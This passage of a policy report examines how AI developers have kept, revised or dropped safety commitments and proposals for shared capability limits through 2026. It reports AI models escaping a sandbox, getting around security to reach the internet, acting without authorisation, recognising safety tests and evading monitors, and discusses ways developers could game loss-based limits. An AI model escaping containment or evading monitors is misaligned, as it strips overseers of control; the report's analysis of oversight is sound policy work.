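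Competition was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic stresses that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, but it may have been close to one. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the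 policy removed the threshold and the requirement.

Two facts count against the idea that Anthropic was rushing to escape its policy, though the timing looks suspicious. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the policy didn't require one. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has also said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. If so, the company had begun to reconsider the pause before it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards.

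### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a commitment that it had used to win trust. Mowshowitz collects many of their arguments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast". But Anthropic's own board could change the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up.

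The defence is that the policy always allowed for revision and, from 2024, included the wider exit clause. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied making a U-turn, but Thomas agreed that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

Anthropic benefited from that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that the company had used the policy to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment and expected that some critics had been dismissed this way, but replied that the voluntary commitments were meant to make similar regulation more likely. Companies that announce climate targets get similar early benefits.

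Several critics nonetheless thought that Anthropic was right to drop the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable. Mowshowitz preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly rather than silently just before a release. They complained that Anthropic should never have made the promise, and said that people should trust its next one less.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it fairly positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they thought the change gave up less than it seemed to. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. The company could have kept the promise and used its exit clause, but it would then have been tempted to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it wasn't. Their main worries are that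 other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

In this report's terms, Anthropic diluted the policy and repealed its central promise. It did so openly, more like Scotland with its emissions target than like the companies that stopped mentioning theirs. It also had an escape clause but changed the policy instead of using it, as several Latin American governments did with their budget limits in the pandemic.

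### A threshold that Anthropic has now met

Version 3.0 replaced the two old thresholds for AI research with a single one, for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic had previously defined the higher of the two thresholds this way. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

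On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in documents for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment finding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold itself.

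Outside evidence supports this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR compared 2026 with 2025, so its estimate doesn't quite match the policy's test, which uses 2018–2024 as the baseline.

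Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to secure a model at this level against state-backed hackers, or to pause if it couldn't. Version 3.0 calls for Anthropic to work on its own list of safety goals, and to get outside review of its risk report if the public version omits important information. The two aren't perfectly comparable, since the old policy judged individual models and the November decision was about models that Anthropic expects to build. Still, less than nine months after removing the threshold's strongest consequence, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

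Anthropic has kept some of its new, non-binding goals. It promised to develop, by January 1, 2027, an automated method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed, so this target was more demanding than an earlier goal of launching some ambitious security projects, which only required starting them. Even so, Anthropic chooses goals it considers achievable, much like the data-entry workers who set their own targets.

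### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from Low to Critical in several areas of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated Medium or lower to be released, and High or lower to be developed further.

The April 2025 version simplified this. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. The new version also dropped persuasion as a risk category.

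OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. The clause has more conditions than Anthropic's 2024 exit clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

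Google DeepMind made its framework conditional as well. The first version, from May 2024, set "critical capability levels" at which models would need stronger protection. In February 2025, Google revised the framework to describe the safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Within about six months, all three companies had added clauses to their policies that took their rivals' behaviour into account. None appears to have formally invoked its clause.

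OpenAI and Google applied extra safeguards when their models neared biological thresholds in the summer of 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High threshold, without proof that it had, and Google took similar precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Like Anthropic, they could add safeguards and still release their models.

OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking ability. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of releasing the model without some of the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes, interprets and enforces its own rules can resolve such ambiguity in its own favour.

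By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's model Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. As with Anthropic, the revision came as a model approached the level at which the old rules would have restricted the company most. But OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs, so the revision wasn't simply a retreat.

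In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that frontier reinforcement learning runs should continue only after structured safety documentation was in place, though the company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI announced more detailed measures on November 18. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. A separate mechanism can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

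The automatic stop is a different kind of if-then commitment. A model's behavior triggers it, and monitors can observe that behavior directly, whereas researchers may argue for months about whether a model has a dangerous ability. Software also carries out the first response, so nobody has to decide under pressure to stop. OpenAI can still decide how soon to restart.

### How many AI pledges companies have kept

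There is no AI equivalent of the study that followed corporate emissions targets to their deadline. The nearest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 16 companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023, on matters such as outside testing and labelling AI-generated content. It scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

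A low score there doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, because companies have good reasons not to describe it. As with the climate targets that disappeared, a company that reports nothing may have succeeded or failed. Most of the White House commitments also had no deadline, so the scores measure effort and openness more than whether a limit survived.

Sixteen companies agreed in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic. That would be 60% of the 20 signatories. xAI published only a draft in time. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date, and published it in August.

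Beyond the easier commitment to publish a framework, the Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed, but in 2026 it said that it cannot follow its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with that pledge. The company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and is free to change them, but then the pledge would rule out very little.

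In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. The company broke up the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received close to that share.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did hold back in 2026, though critics had predicted for years that they never would. In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment it ran in (Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios described the pause as a two-week stop to some reinforcement learning.

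A month later OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, because an internal model had got around security measures and gained access to the internet. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During the pause, the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which had to be weighed against its unauthorised behaviour.

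On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced two steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first was to delay pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

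As a second step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment.

Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but the pause may have set Anthropic back by less than that, because it could keep improving existing models in the meantime. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much damage, although a one-day rise can have many causes.

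Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the 14-day waiting period into an existing forecasting model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than 14 days because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is still small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in the subtitle of *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it".

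These steps also seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier argument that stopping alone would be pointless. In June 2026, the company supported a pause only if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). By November, it was willing to delay pretraining even if other labs did not. The most likely explanation is that it thinks it can tolerate a delay of six weeks but not a year. OpenAI's two pauses had also shown that a leading company could stop briefly and recover.

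### Prior rules or decisions at the time

| Action | What prompted it | Whether an earlier rule called for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | A model that might have passed a threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | A model escaped its sandbox | Not clearly, though its framework called for a halt at the Critical level |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | A model gained internet access | Not clearly; OpenAI pointed to the incident |
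| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Possibly, through OpenAI's standards for release |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher standard for the next model | No, Anthropic had only recently adopted the standard |

Written thresholds led companies to add safeguards, while the pauses mostly followed incidents or decisions by executives. In his essay, Amodei begins his account of the pretraining delay with a recent decision to require a higher standard, and he presents the delay as voluntary. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the company could already pause whenever it thought fit, so the policy permitted the delay without requiring it.

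If companies decided on these pauses at the time, a written promise to pause is a poor predictor of whether a company will. Anthropic had such a promise for more than two years and never paused under it. Nine months after dropping it, the company delayed training. Frightening incidents, public pressure and how close the nearest rival is would be better predictors. All of the pauses came within about four months, when both companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown and politicians were paying attention. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Companies could abandon this kind of restraint as quickly as they adopted it, without breaking any rule.

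The more favourable reading is that the rules worked indirectly. To apply a threshold, a company has to hire people to test and monitor its models, and give somebody the authority to object. Those people may notice the incident that leads to a pause. OpenAI's model was also close to a level at which the framework would have required a halt, which may have made a short pause easier to accept. The Philippine smoking contracts also had an effect even though most people broke them. On this view, weakening the policies could eventually reduce restraint, even though no pause followed directly from them.

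A pause that came after a company reached a threshold, but without an incident, would help to distinguish the two readings. Anthropic's delay is the closest case. It became public 20 days after the company declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, and nothing had gone wrong. But the company hasn't linked the two, and it was probably already planning the delay while it was writing the declaration.

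Mowshowitz promised in April 2026 to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost, and six weeks is a borderline case. What Anthropic does in January will provide some more evidence. Extending the delay while its rivals keep training would be much stronger evidence that it will accept a real loss. If it resumes on time, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model met the higher standard unless Anthropic publishes that standard.

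## Proposals for shared capability limits, tested against the record

Each of the 2026 pauses held back one company, but many people in the industry wanted a way to hold back all of them. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Kaplan and Amodei. *Pacing the Frontier* said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but it did not say when anyone should slow down or by how much.

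By October the industry had discussed at least three proposals, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained to staff. Developers would probably find it hard to agree on one, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

### How a capability trigger differs from a date

Unlike a fixed date, which arrives whatever the restricted parties do, a capability limit binds only when a developer has built, or is about to build, a model that reaches it, and nobody knows when that will be.

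Tying a limit to capability instead of a date should in some ways help it survive. Governments often postpone dated limits because technology has improved more slowly than they hoped, as California did with its electric-car mandate. A capability limit wouldn't need postponing, because it restricts no one until the technology arrives. It also takes effect sooner if progress is unexpectedly fast. And developers may accept it more readily while none of them knows who will reach it first, as the uncertainty theory predicts.

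But the same uncertainty discourages preparation. A developer that thinks the threshold is five years away has little reason to build safeguards this year, and a government has little reason to hire inspectors.

A capability limit is also easier to dispute than a fixed date such as December 30, because people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. The American minimum efficiency standard for light bulbs took effect three and a half years late because two administrations disagreed about whether its conditions had been met. Anthropic's biology tests could not establish whether its models were dangerous.

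Such disputes are harder to settle because developers usually measure their own models' capabilities. Governments also compile their own budget figures, but lenders and the IMF can check those, while few outsiders can test an unreleased model. A company that expects a high result to stop its work has reason to test late or to interpret the results in its own favor.

Finally, the reward for crossing a capability limit is greatest when the limit binds. A developer that crosses the limit while its rivals respect it gets a better product than theirs, and possibly a better tool for building its next model, whereas Dominica gains no lead over its neighbours by missing its debt target. In the earlier example of present bias, a limit cost 10 and brought a benefit of 15. If the chance to pull ahead raised the cost to 18, even a perfectly patient company would drop the limit.

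### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. The limits would be based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would set a first limit, state what they had to achieve before passing it, and then set further limits. Pachocki's example of such an achievement is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as models improve.

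In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. *Log-perplexity* measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen before:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that this is the same quantity as cross-entropy loss, and that OpenAI measures it on its internal source code.

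Most of the values below come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% |
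| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A limit based on loss would avoid the main fault of California's compute threshold. A developer that finds a way to train an equally good model with less compute can stay under the threshold, but the model's loss will be the same.

It is much less clear what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Pachocki admits to not knowing which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which point on OpenAI's chart.

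### How soon a limit on loss could bind

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for the non-profit METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The lines show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Suppose developers set a limit 0.05 below the best current model. They would reach it in 2.3 years at the older rate (0.05 / 0.022) and in less than four months at the 2026 rate (0.05 / 0.156). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the older rate and under five months at the 2026 rate.

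A company that accepted such a limit in 2025 could have expected to give up nothing for more than two years. A shorter lead time gives opponents less time to weaken the limit. At the 7% yearly risk used earlier for illustration, about 85% of limits would survive for 2.3 years and 98% for four months. A shorter lead time also leaves less time to develop the monitoring that would let developers move past the limit. The EU took about eight months just to postpone its rules on high-risk AI.

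The 2026 rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the drop was a one-off catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

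Two indices of what finished models can do, however, have stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that the measures diverge because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Whatever the reason, a limit could bind without warning if set on one measure and roughly on schedule if set on another, so developers would have a lot to argue about when choosing a measure.

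### Ways around a limit on loss

Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, supports shared measures for pacing but objects to using loss alone. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher.

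A cap on loss could also make development riskier. Kaplan expects developers to respond by training smaller models and then relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic is also concerned that developers would use the wait to find better ways to train.

That would create an *overhang*, a stock of progress that developers have made but not yet used. Suppose a limit holds for a year while researchers keep improving their methods at the usual rate. After it ends, a developer needs two months to train a model with everything they have learned. Fourteen months after the limit began, the developer has made a year's progress in two months and is only two months behind where it would have been without the limit.

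The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts this objection but still thinks the limit would be worthwhile. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time does good. In the example, people would have had a year to study models that were not getting more capable. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods as well, though that would presumably be harder to inspect than a single training run.

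They also agree that finished models could keep improving under a cap. They think it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They therefore consider the proposal incomplete, but still useful because developers could add other limits later.

The researcher David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that log-perplexity depends on how a model's software splits text into tokens. Anthropic's software produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p is 910 for both. The log-perplexity is 0.91 for a model whose software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.70 for one whose software splits it into 1,300, which would put the second model at the edge of Pachocki's window.

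Three OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that the company had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since dividing by the number of characters would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues likewise think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. But Manheim also objected that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

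A developer could also deliberately make its model's loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite (−ln 0) and keep it above any limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Manheim's post, thinks developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Manheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

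Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check them. These measures would cover reinforcement learning, but some would be slow or unreliable. METR spent about 11 weeks estimating the speedup at Anthropic. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall by about 0.033 in that time, two-thirds of the way to a limit 0.05 away. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them, which would especially weaken the evasion tests.

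### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei opposes a full halt but wants the whole industry to slow down. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) begins by giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, an idea borrowed from the supervisors who work inside some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

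Some of these proposals would need government help because, as Amodei notes, companies face legal difficulties in coordinating. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. Republican politicians made the same argument against the banks' climate alliance, which fell apart within a year.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under one proposed speed limit, described by Faisal, companies that train a new internal model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock modelled that version and estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

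A waiting period combines the two kinds of trigger. A new frontier model starts the period, which then ends on a fixed date. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, so ambiguous evidence does not undermine the rule. Companies could still argue about whether a model advances the frontier or whether a particular experiment counts as AI research.

Each wait lasts only 60 days, which should make the rule easier to keep. But every frontier model starts a new wait, so companies would have frequent chances to ask for an exception. Congress faced similarly recurring cuts to doctors' fees and delayed them 17 times. Those cuts accumulated, however, so each delay made the next one more tempting. A company that skipped one wait would still face only 60 days the next time.

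A waiting period also creates an overhang, since the more capable model already exists. Its developer could start using it for research the day the wait ended, or earlier if a rival broke the rule.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

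President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, so enforcement is left to the companies and the people they let in to check them. Basu describes it as self-regulation. Companies are asked to put controls in place but not required to stop at a given level of capability, so they can keep to the accord without slowing down.

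The accord could still lead to a stricter rule. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Altman has argued that discussing perplexity limits would help the companies keep the promise they made in it to develop common standards. The six signatories have not agreed on what comes next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety.

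### No limits, or a halt now

Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI and treats American dominance in it as part of his legacy. The strongest arguments for that position are that limits could delay useful medicines and give the lead to countries that don't take part. Amodei makes both arguments against a pause, though not against slowing down. Kaplan's data suggest another argument, that a limit based on a poor measure can block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one.

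Even if Congress passed a law on AI, an administration that disliked it could decline to enforce it. The first Trump administration did this with light bulb rules, and the second did it with the TikTok ban.

Manheim argues that all training should stop until developers have agreed on rules, because the danger is high and poorly understood. Stein-Perlman questions conditional limits because nobody currently knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and doesn't expect anyone to find a way soon. Stein-Perlman would prefer a cap on computing power or, failing that, delays before companies can use new models.

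An immediate halt would reverse the usual default, because developers who wanted to resume would have to agree on rules first, and disagreement would leave the halt in place. It would also avoid the long lead time in which opponents can weaken a limit. But people are least willing to accept a limit when its full burden falls on them immediately, as it would on those who adopted a halt. Amodei calls a halt infeasible, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is also an if-then commitment but has no test that outsiders could check.

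### How the proposals compare

The ratings below use six features that theory or the earlier cases suggest can help a limit survive. The evidence for them is uneven. The phase-outs provide some evidence that early steps help, but they could not test whether it matters that a limit also binds rivals. The support for a planned escape clause is mainly theoretical.

| Proposal | Rivals bound | Clear measure | Independent judge | Small early steps | Costly way out | Planned escape clause |
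|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Those that agree | Partly | None named | Partly | No | No |
| Kaplan's three measures | Those that agree | Partly | Yes | Not stated | No | No |
| Amodei's waiting period, as a law | Yes, in the US | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Manheim's full stop | All, if adopted | Mostly | None named | No | Not stated | No |

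Amodei's waiting period scores best, largely because it would be a law. But no bill exists and the hard bargaining over its terms has not begun, which is reason to distrust the score. Colorado's AI Act would also have scored well when it passed in 2024, but legislators voted in 2025 to delay it before it took effect.

The first limit in Pachocki's seemingly gradual series might be at a loss of 0.68–0.70, where Pachocki already expects major new abilities. Developers would find it easier to keep a trial agreement, such as one to pause for two weeks at a higher loss and let outsiders check the measurement. They would learn, before much depended on the answer, whether they could agree that someone had crossed a limit.

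Under Pachocki's plan, slow progress on monitoring would keep the restriction in place. This exit is better designed than that of the EU's 1993 ban on animal-tested cosmetics, which was to start unless alternatives were progressing too slowly, so slow science delayed the restriction. But developers who wanted Pachocki's restriction lifted would have an incentive to lower the milestone, or to declare that a mediocre monitoring method had met it. The plan therefore has a serious gap, because it doesn't name a judge. Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party.

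None of the voluntary proposals makes it hard to leave. One remedy, taken from Laibson's model, is a delay before a decision to quit takes effect. With six months' notice, a developer improving at the 2026 rate would have to announce its departure while its best model was still 0.078 below the limit to avoid being held back. At the older rate, it could wait until its best model was 0.011 below, so the notice period would need to be much longer to have the same effect.

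An escape clause would also have to deal with a rival outside the agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote such clauses into their own policies and kept the power to decide when the clauses applied. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide are a better model, because they lapsed unless the other members agreed to new ones.

### Where climate and budgets are poor guides

A government that misses a deficit limit can borrow less the following year. A developer can delete a model that crossed a capability limit, but its researchers will still know how to build another, and thieves may already have copied the weights. Amodei feared in September that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If a single breach can do that much damage, a compliance rate of 60% or 90% is a poor measure of whether the limit has worked.

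Overhangs are also much worse in AI than in most of the earlier cases. A country that closes its coal plants for a year can't burn several years' worth of coal in the month after reopening them. So a capability limit that holds for a year and then collapses may achieve less than a climate limit that lasts as long.

Safety tests also have an unusual weakness, because an AI model may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. Volkswagen, by contrast, had to program its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test.

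The small number of developers is an advantage, since an agreement among five or six companies would cover most of the AI frontier today. The EU's deforestation law, by contrast, depends on huge numbers of importers. CFC production was also concentrated in a few large companies, which made it easier to phase out. However, the Montreal Protocol limited trade with countries that stayed outside it, and American AI companies have no comparable leverage over Chinese developers. The US government does restrict chip exports, but it started before anyone proposed a shared limit, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking China's cooperation. So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
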